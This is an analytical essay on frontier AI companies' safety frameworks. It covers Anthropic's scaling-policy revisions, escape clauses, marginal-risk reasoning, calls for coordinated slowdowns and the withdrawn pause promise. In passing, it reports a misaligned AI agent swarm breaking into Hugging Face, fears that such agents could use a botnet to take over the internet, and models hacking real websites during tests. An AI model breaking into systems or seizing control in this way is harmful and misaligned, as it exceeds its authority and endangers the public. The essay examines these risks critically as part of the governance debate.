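- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it can.
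- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay.

In terms of the model above, Anthropic's second commitment is a promise to rivals that it will be careful if they are visibly careful. This could help if each company is rushing mainly because it expects the others to. But the promises to delay don't cover the most worrying situation, a close race in which nobody can tell how careful the others are. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

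OpenAI's framework does less about structural harm. Its threshold for AI self-improvement concerns the pace of research, but the company tracks a danger only if it can trace a path from an ability to a severe harm and test for that ability. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of human influence might well be impossible to remedy, but it would fail the testing requirement. The federation noted that the 2023 framework also tracked persuasion, a model's power to change what people believe. Persuasion is at least related to the health of public debate, but it isn't one of the three areas OpenAI tracks now.

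Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but it covers people misusing a persuasive model, not the effect of millions of ordinary conversations. The company's framework has also described frontier AI safety as a global public good and warned that some protections will be much less valuable to society unless other developers adopt them. This is much the same point as the federation's.

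### Trying to slow down together

The obvious remedy for a race is for the companies to slow down together, and in September 2026 several of their leaders said they wanted to. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, and worried that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of AI agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

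Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with access similar to employees', and he committed Anthropic to this immediately. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and he wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify the other side's compliance.

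Evaluators are important to the rest of the plan because a company is more likely to slow down if it can trust its rivals to do the same. In the two-company model, a promise to be careful provides little assurance if each company gains by secretly breaking it.

In response, the leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, recorded what they and others said. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and OpenAI agreed to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Earlier in the year, he had suggested giving competitors a week or two to test each other's new models, since they have both the expertise and a motive to find faults. Demis Hassabis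 of Google DeepMind, who had already proposed an industry-funded standards body, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces "significant liability" if it doesn't. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, said that market forces were enough. In the model above, this would mean that companies stand to lose more than 1,500 units. That could be true of ordinary harms, where a lawsuit might cost a company more than it gained by hurrying. It is much less plausible for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

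### Who gets to set the pace

Other critics accepted that the race was dangerous but didn't trust its leaders to end it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. If all the companies slow down by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators but said that "a handful of entities" must not control the process.

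These objections involve two structural risks, and an agreement that reduces one may increase the other. If a few companies coordinate closely, they have less reason to race, but they also gain more control over a technology that everyone will depend on. This is a good argument for involving governments and outside experts in such an agreement, but a weaker one for having no agreement.

American competition law created a more immediate obstacle. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, hoping to represent all paying subscribers. Huamani reported their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on the day Amodei's essay appeared, and that subscribers would get less for their money. They objected to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability",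 not to a company slowing down by itself.

The plaintiffs would allow each company to restrain itself independently. If the model above is roughly right, telling companies to do this won't work, because a company that is careful by itself falls behind in the race. But the plaintiffs accepted that the companies could ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption from competition law, and they have a point that a private deal between powerful rivals deserves suspicion. It is also unclear that there was a deal, because publicly praising an essay is not the same as agreeing to limit training runs.

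Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver before starting work. A waiver looked unlikely. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

On 29 September, the White House and six AI companies signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei has since said that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Those steps could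 help with the problem of trust, but the government is also telling companies to press ahead, which doesn't help them slow down.

### How much time the delays would buy

On 30 November, Amodei added figures to his proposal, suggesting a law that would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next faster than people can check the models. Meanwhile, Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier. It would also delay the early, most general stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

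Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much different delays would slow AI progress. A 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working during the delay and use what they learn in the later training run. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this postponement.

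These median estimates are very uncertain, and the figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's voluntary wait would provide a few weeks of delay. Even if the estimates are several times too low, the delays are short compared with what Amodei said he wanted. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

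*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is scathing about Amodei's second essay. Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50. After reading the second, he thought 85 would have been more accurate. As an optimistic case, he assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself in earnest, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days.

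Lifland was less critical. He thought the 14-day wait was non-negligible and good practice for longer ones, which seems fair, since a company that has never kept a new model out of its own research doesn't know what problems that will cause. Investors didn't seem to expect the delays to cost Anthropic much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's share price is weak evidence.

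A company can't easily delay much longer by itself, because it would lose more of its lead. Lifland thinks the same problem arises between countries. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Their disagreement is largely about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely. Democratic countries might manage by themselves if it takes a year or two, but not if it takes a decade.

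### Whether a company policy was ever the right tool

Developers can reply that nobody should expect a scaling policy to solve these problems, just as nobody faults a company's fire safety plan for not covering climate change. The federation itself concluded that public policy should fill the gap. Anthropic also has a usage policy and a research programme on AI's effects on society, so it may still address harms that its scaling policy leaves out.

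This is a good reply to anyone who wants scaling policies to prevent structural harm, but a developer should still tell readers what its policy leaves out. Anthropic does this in part by stating that no single developer can ensure safety across the industry. But it presents this mainly as a problem of other companies having weaker safeguards. A reader wouldn't learn that some dangers, such as the slow loss of human influence, would remain even if every company had excellent safeguards.

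Anthropic's own statements make the omission harder to defend. The company defines catastrophic risk to include the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which covers much of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried about. It also says the policy is meant to show how the benefits of its models will exceed their costs for the world as a whole, which is a broader claim than it would need if it only wanted to prevent theft and misuse.

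Anthropic also weighs costs and benefits unevenly. When it relies on the argument that its models add little to the existing danger, it must discuss in its Risk Reports the benefits of advancing the frontier, including its ability to contribute to safety research and influence policy. Those benefits depend on its position in the race. The policy doesn't specifically require Anthropic to estimate how much it speeds up the race, although its chief executive accepts that being ahead has this effect. Anthropic could add that estimate to its next report without waiting for a rival, a court or Congress to act, and it could list the structural harms that its safeguards don't address.

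## Escape clauses and the withdrawn promise to pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy promised a pause if safeguards weren't ready, but it also let the company loosen its limits if a much more reckless developer was ahead. Campos criticized this escape clause in October 2023, arguing that every developer sees itself as the responsible one. If every company has such a clause and thinks the others are more reckless, they can all loosen their limits while believing they have kept their word.

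The same objection came up three years later in a debate about SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). The blogger Scott Alexander opposed SURA and wanted to keep open a plan in which the careful companies get as far ahead as they can, then use that lead to work on safety. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this plan differs in tone from a nationalist's plan to win the race but is essentially the same, because both rest on the idea that "we are the good guys" and should therefore build the dangerous technology first.

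Some companies are more careful than others, so a developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals may be right. But if each company applies the rule using its own opinion of its rivals, a developer that is wrong about this will reach the same conclusion as one that is right.

### How Anthropic's clause widened

The original clause set a high bar, which an ordinary commercial rival with mediocre safeguards would not have met. GovAI quotes its example of an "extreme emergency", in which "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and AI was useful for stopping it. This is close to a plea of self-defence, since Anthropic would be taking a risk to prevent a worse one.

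Version 2.0 made the escape clause much easier to invoke. It applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It did not require the developer to be malicious, a catastrophe to be imminent, or Anthropic's models to help prevent one. The justification also changed. According to the text quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company might lower its safeguards "because the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

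Version 3.0 needs no such clause, because Anthropic removed the promise that the clause qualified. GovAI describes this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are, because it now defaults to the weaker safeguards instead of the stronger ones.

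### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework also has an escape clause. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

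OpenAI's clause is stricter than the one in Anthropic's version 2.0 in one way, because a rival that is only about to cross a threshold doesn't count. It also sets a minimum, which Anthropic's clause did not, because OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival. But if that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could give up many of its own and still meet the minimum.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework treats some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that DeepMind's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It doesn't specify what a rival would have to do to affect that decision, or require DeepMind to announce a change of course. DeepMind published this version a year before Anthropic's version 3.0, so Anthropic was not the first to make its safeguards depend on other companies, though its retreat was more conspicuous because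 it had promised more.

### How small additions become a large risk

Anthropic justified lower safeguards on the grounds that its incremental risk was small. This is marginal-risk reasoning, which judges a model by how much danger it adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. Such reasoning is often sensible. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to pick a lock, a second company does little harm by releasing another.

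This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. For example, if the annual chance of a catastrophe were 1% and five companies in turn released models that each added half a percentage point, the chance would rise to 3.5%.

| Company | Risk before its release | Risk after its release | Increase relative to the existing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 1.5% | 50% |
| B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 33% |
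| C | 2.0% | 2.5% | 25% |
| D | 2.5% | 3.0% | 20% |
| E | 3.0% | 3.5% | 17% |

Each company can truthfully say that it added only half a percentage point of risk. Company E can also say that most of the risk was already there. Compared with that higher existing risk, its contribution looks a third as large as Company A's, although both added the same amount. The total reaches 3.5% without anyone having decided that this level is acceptable.

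Suppose five companies each offer an unguarded model, and a terrorist needs only one. Removing any one model would not reduce the risk, so each company can correctly say that it adds none. Yet the risk from these models would disappear if all five companies guarded theirs. Each company's claim is true only while at least one other company leaves its model unguarded, and the others may be making the same claim.

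In version 3.0, Anthropic defines marginal risk relative to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is questionable, because rivals partly respond to what Anthropic does. The policy provides some protection against misuse of the marginal-risk argument. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total, and its board and Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk. In the example, readers might learn that the total had reached 3.5%. But the policy sets no total above which Anthropic must stop using the argument.

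### What version 3.0 kept, weakened and added

Under the new policy, Anthropic abandoned some of its safety promises about the future, but it did not lower any safeguard it already had in place. Most headlines were therefore only partly fair in saying that it was abandoning its safety promises.

| Subject | Before 24 February 2026 | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same or stronger, whatever rivals do |
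| Security against state hackers | A requirement expected at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Security research, logging, model testing and public reports; the full safety argument is a recommendation |
| Safeguards not ready in time | A pause, subject to the escape clause | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
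| Public assessment of risk | Mainly reports tied to particular models | Regular Risk Reports that also cover some internal models |
| Plans for better safeguards | Requirements for two levels above current models | Requirements for the next level, and a public Roadmap of nonbinding goals |

Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, which the company had been assessing without a formal threshold. GovAI found no explanation and guessed that Anthropic no longer considered these dangers likely to be catastrophic. Less than two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability.

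The two promises to delay are narrower than they look. The one that applies when Anthropic is well ahead lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead, so it ends if a rival catches up, however dangerous Anthropic's model is. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have the clear evidence of a lead that this promise requires.

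The other promise applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a good safety argument, so one competitor that can't is enough to cancel it. If Anthropic had four such competitors, and each independently had a 70% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it is only about 24%. Anthropic would also need to know that all four had met it.

Outside these two situations, the policy doesn't say when Anthropic would stop. GovAI notes that it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet the modest commitments it still makes unconditionally.

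### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defended it in a long blog post, and Anthropic published a shorter official explanation. Together they make the following case:

1. The total risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so one company can't keep it low alone.
2. If a careful company stopped to build safeguards and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.
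3. The company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence everyone else.
4. The strongest safeguards may be impossible without help from governments, so a promised pause could last for years.
5. A company facing such a pause has an incentive not to declare that its model has crossed a threshold, which distorts its assessment of the risk.
6. It should therefore promise only what it will do regardless of its rivals, and describe the remaining danger honestly.

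Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily. It rejected this option because such loose definitions would have defeated the purpose of the policy, and the company deserves some credit for weakening the promise openly.

The claim about incentives fits Anthropic's behaviour. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 safeguards without proof that its model needed them, when the burden was reasonable. In November 2026 it declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, after removing the requirements that meeting the threshold would once have triggered. Securities law may have had more to do with that declaration than the new policy did, but both cases are consistent with a company admitting danger more readily when doing so places little burden on it.

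However, admitting a danger achieves less when the company doesn't have to pause. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have moved others to act. If Anthropic called the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justified releasing the model anyway, it wouldn't get the same reaction. Karnofsky disagrees about the signal. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look deluded and to encourage its rivals, and he thought a company in the lead was better placed to propose a truce.

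### Stopping for good and stopping for a while

Whether a company should ever pause alone depends largely on how likely others are to follow and how much it loses if they don't. RogerDearnaley offered rough figures in a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If things have about an 80% chance of going well when your own company develops advanced AI quickly, and about 60% when anyone else does, then pausing alone looks unwise.

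That comparison leaves out the chance that other companies follow. Suppose a general pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and that Anthropic could bring one about by stopping permanently with probability p. Stopping would be better if:

0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.80

So p would have to be more than about 57%, which is a lot to hope for. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a more modest plan. One company stops its frontier training, moves the affected staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. If a failed attempt cost the company only a little of its lead, the chance of a good outcome might fall from 80% to 78% instead of 60%. The condition would then be:

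0.95p + 0.78(1 − p) > 0.80

Now p only has to exceed about 12%. The 95% and 78% are invented, but the gap between the two answers doesn't depend much on their exact values. Anthropic's argument is strong against a permanent stop but much weaker against a trial pause. A company that has stopped training for two months can still do safety research on the models it has, and governments are unlikely to stop listening to it.

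Irving's plan differs from the old promise, which would have required Anthropic to wait until its safeguards were ready. But Anthropic could have replaced that promise with a commitment to pause for a fixed time and then reconsider. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to justify a commitment.

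Irving also argues that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors are doing and how they would respond. This counts against conditional promises like those in Anthropic's appendix, which a company can keep only by acting on such evidence. Karnofsky himself had modest hopes for the appendix, which he saw more as a way to signal intentions than as a solution to the race.

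Some critics reject this reasoning altogether. Häggström considers it an obvious moral principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) is a little less absolute, saying that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Anthropic would answer that it has one, because if it stopped, a less careful company would do the same thing slightly later. Its critics then have to say whether they doubt this prediction or would want Anthropic to stop even if it were true.

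### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

A separate complaint is that Anthropic broke its word, even if the new policy is better. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company accountable for the broken promise.

The evidence that Anthropic employees presented the policy as binding is fairly strong. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which a critic said the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had defended scaling policies under Campos's post, replied that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the policy. He quoted the passage in which Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its models if its safety procedures fell behind. Habryka says Anthropic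 employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, an allusion to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

Hubinger has since explained that he was describing where the lines were, and hadn't said that Anthropic would never move them. From the start, the policy allowed Anthropic to revise it and included an escape clause. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after the original policy came out, says he never thought unilateral commitments were a good idea and wishes the first version had not given such a strong impression of making them. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky had been consistent about this.

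These defences show that the promise was weaker than many people believed, but they don't explain why employees defended it so firmly to people who suspected it was weak. The policy could not bind Anthropic, because its board could change it whenever it liked. GovAI, which largely accepts Anthropic's reasons for the change, says that the company gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Anthropic benefited, because people who feared advanced AI could work there or support it, believing that it would stop if its safeguards fell behind.

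It wasn't the first such disappointment. Mowshowitz recalls that many people had understood Anthropic to be promising not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later advanced. He grants that Anthropic may never have strictly promised this, but says it knew people were making major decisions on that understanding. By April 2026 he had concluded that the company's policy contained "no commitments, only statements of intent". That is too sweeping, since Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing safeguards and publish Risk Reports. But readers now have good reason to ask what Anthropic would lose by withdrawing each promise.

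### GovAI's mixed verdict

GovAI's analysis, which gives the views of its two writers and not the organisation's, is the most balanced assessment of the change. They first reacted rather negatively, mainly because Anthropic seemed more likely to release models that posed unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. They became more positive after a closer look, because they had never thought Anthropic very likely to pause and the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. They also valued the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, especially because the latter cover models that only Anthropic's staff use.

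They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, but this would give it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred.

But the incentive they identified in the second option remains. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model partly by arguing that it adds little to the total risk, so the company has a reason to underestimate that contribution. The extra approval and disclosure make this harder, but the company's own staff produce the estimate.

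The three options also leave out compromises, some of which GovAI itself suggested. Anthropic could have committed a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the safety goals on its Roadmap, or required the board to approve every model above a certain capability level. Neither step would have depended on rivals or taken away much of Anthropic's lead.

GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return. The worry was reasonable, because many had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, but there is little evidence so far that this has happened. Google DeepMind's safeguards already depended on what its rivals did. OpenAI began to rewrite its framework in August 2026, but it did so after the Hugging Face break-in and presented the rewrite as a response to more capable models.

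GovAI's most awkward criticism starts from Anthropic's own argument that one company can't solve the problem alone. If so, Anthropic should push hard for rules that bind everyone, and its efforts seemed to fall short of that. Karnofsky had written that sufficient regulation didn't look likely. Critics replied that Anthropic, as one of the world's most influential AI companies, can help make it more likely.

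In his November essay, Amodei has since proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft left out some of what the company eventually wanted. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino said the ideas about pacing AI were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

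### Calvin and Amodei

The leaked bill led to the most direct public exchange about the withdrawn promise. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that Anthropic's response to its critics still did not address the central issue. He listed nine things that made him doubt the company, including its enormous purchases of computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". He also listed version 3.0 of the scaling policy, which he said had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which he said contained no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally.

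Amodei replied two days later. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some matters on the list better, including the bill and the comment about second place. He defended the changes to the scaling policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He regarded the business decisions as ordinary consequences of a strategy that works best at the frontier, which was a more polite version of the comment about second place.

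Amodei also gave nine examples of decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His other examples included biological filters so strict that biologists joke about them, and Anthropic's support for California's safety law when such laws were unpopular.

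Mowshowitz praised Amodei for replying at length and agreed that the decisions had been costly, though he thought other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. It answers Calvin's fifth point only indirectly, because he was asking what Anthropic had bound itself to do later, when a delay might cost much more. The Mythos delay illustrates both positions, since Anthropic held the model back without a rule requiring it to, but nobody outside the company could have relied on it to do so.

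The delay also supports Anthropic's claim that a lead doesn't last. By October, the company was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

### Pausing without a promise

Nine months after withdrawing its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused anyway. Amodei's November essay described three separate decisions, which some news reports treated as one. Anthropic postponed the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough. It restricted its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

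Anthropic had promised decisions like these in version 1.0. In each case it judged that its safeguards had fallen behind its models, and it waited. Amodei said that no incident had forced the training delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

Supporters of version 3.0 can say that flexibility worked, since Anthropic held back without a rule requiring it. Critics can say that if Anthropic could stop for six weeks, the old promise was less impractical than the company had claimed. But Karnofsky had worried about pauses lasting years while Anthropic built defences against the most capable states, and six weeks is weak evidence about whether the company would accept a pause that long. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but this pause may be too short to count.

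Voluntary pauses are also hard to verify. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training some new models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that a false announcement would be so egregious that somebody inside the company would expose it. A rule written in advance would have helped outsiders judge the pause, because they could have asked which safeguard was missing and whether it was ready when training resumed. Instead, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic might extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January.

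He made a larger promise in the same essay. He believes AI can be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise has no escape clause for reckless rivals, so as written it is stronger than anything in the scaling policy. But it would take effect only if Anthropic's leaders gave up the belief they founded the company on, and nobody else could tell whether they had.

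## Whether the policies mislead the public about risk

Amodei's promise to stop would take effect only if Anthropic's leaders changed their minds, so outsiders rely heavily on the company's own account to judge the danger. In 2023, Campos accused the developers of scaling policies of "selling a rosy and misleading picture" of the risks. This complaint could mean any of four things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

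| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The name "responsible scaling" assumes that scaling will continue | The wording, and signs that developers don't treat stopping as a real option |
| The texts sound more certain than the evidence allows | Confident passages with weak tests or estimates behind them |
| Readers infer that someone has shown the risk to be low | Surveys or experiments on what people believe after reading or hearing about a policy |
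| The appearance of self-control lowers demand for regulation | Signs that voters or legislators wanted weaker rules because of the policies |

Critics can argue for the first two claims from the documents and the test results. The other two are about what readers conclude and then do, and nobody can learn that from the documents. An overconfident policy might mislead no one because hardly anyone reads it. Hearing only a policy's name might also reassure millions of people, even if its text is carefully hedged.

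### What the name assumes

The Federation of American Scientists preferred OpenAI's term, "Preparedness Framework", because "responsible scaling" presupposes that companies will keep adding computing power and capabilities. Campos objected that including "scaling" in the name prejudges the result of the safety test.

The critics are right about the wording of the name "Responsible Scaling Policy", but the name probably matters less than the policy's text. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, so anyone who read beyond the title learned that scaling might stop. Anthropic has since withdrawn that general promise, so the name suits the current policy better than it suited the original.

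Other companies' names for these policies also carry assumptions. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, but people usually prepare for things they can't prevent, such as hurricanes, and OpenAI can decide not to build a dangerous model. Google DeepMind calls its policy the Frontier Safety Framework, although the company still has to demonstrate that its models are safe.

Campos suggested the name "Voluntary Safety Commitments". "Voluntary" makes clear that the company chose its own rules, and the phrase doesn't imply that scaling will continue. He also wanted the name to signal that the measures weren't meant to be sufficient or to serve as a basis for regulation, which is hard to convey in three words. "Safety commitments" still sounds reassuring, and "commitments" would now overstate a policy that Mowshowitz thinks contains only statements of intent. Anthropic has in effect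 adopted "voluntary", the more useful part of the suggestion, since it calls version 3.0 "our voluntary framework" in the first sentence.

Campos also suggested a harsher name, "catastrophic scaling", for the case where a company can't rule out a 1% risk of extinction. The argument for that name depends on the 1% figure, which he got by asking people he knew.

### Three examples from 2023

Campos's case that the texts were overconfident rests largely on three examples. One is that Anthropic called the risk from misaligned models "speculative" in version 1.0. The company gave about three lines of argument for why the next generation of models was unlikely to pose this risk. Campos thought a company should treat its own ignorance as a reason for concern, but readers who take "speculative" to mean far-fetched will treat that ignorance as a reason not to worry.

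But "speculative" can also mean that nobody has much evidence either way, which was a fair description in 2023. The federation, which had no models to sell, also described loss of control as one of the "more speculative" risks, so Anthropic was probably repeating a common view and not inventing a comforting one. The description now looks less fair because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's own models hacked real websites during tests, and Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk in August 2026.

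Campos's next example was a chart from ARC Evals with an area marked "Safe region". He complained that ARC Evals had not argued for the path the chart showed. He and others expected language models to reach a level of risk that nobody could manage in the foreseeable future. A defender could say the chart shows the goal, with a developer staying inside the region by stopping whenever its protections fall behind. But readers can't easily tell whether the chart shows a goal or a forecast, and without a measure of the risk, nobody could have said whether a particular model was inside the region.

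Campos's strongest example is that Anthropic declared its protections appropriate before measuring the threat. In version 1.0 of its policy, the company set out protections for ASL-3 models, which might have some ability to help with biological weapons, and described its standards as "appropriate to a model's potential for catastrophic risk". In the same document, it wrote that it was still working out how AI might contribute to biological attacks and what its models could do. Campos asked whether any measurement could make Anthropic stop for two years and discard its ASL-3 standard.

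It was reasonable to write a standard before good measurements existed, because waiting would have left a developer with no standard in the meantime. But Anthropic could have called the standard provisional. Later events give Campos some support. Anthropic's evidence on biological risk was still ambiguous in 2026, but the company had kept the ASL-3 standard.

Anthropic now publishes much more evidence, which makes overconfidence easier to detect. METR has found two examples: a February 2026 conclusion about automated research that rested on weak evidence, and the August phrase "less than a factor of 2". Both statements were more reassuring than the published evidence justified, though neither was false. The claim that the texts are overconfident is therefore well supported, at least for Anthropic.

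### The opening statement Campos wanted

Campos thought developers could fix much of this with a few sentences at the top of each policy. Each developer would explain that making very strong promises alone would hurt its chances in the AI race, so the policy contained only the best measures it could take without coordination. It would then admit that nobody could show these measures to be sufficient. Campos drafted several versions of that admission, ranging from "we don't know" to "it is probably not".

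He also wanted each company to publish or point to a second list of the measures it thought would be enough, and to ask governments to enforce them. A company could promise to follow the second list itself if every other large developer did too, enforcement was reliable, and the government approved the arrangement under competition law.

Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, and said in his comment that he didn't think anyone's disagreement depended on that. If people inside the debate took the policies' insufficiency for granted, it should have been easy for Anthropic to admit it to everyone else on the first page.

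By February 2026, Anthropic had adopted most of the plan, though it didn't credit Campos. It explains in the introduction to version 3.0 that one careful developer can't keep the overall risk low while others race ahead. Its recommendations for the whole industry resemble Campos's second list. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' efforts if all of them can make a strong safety argument. This is similar to Campos's conditional commitment, but it doesn't depend on enforcement.

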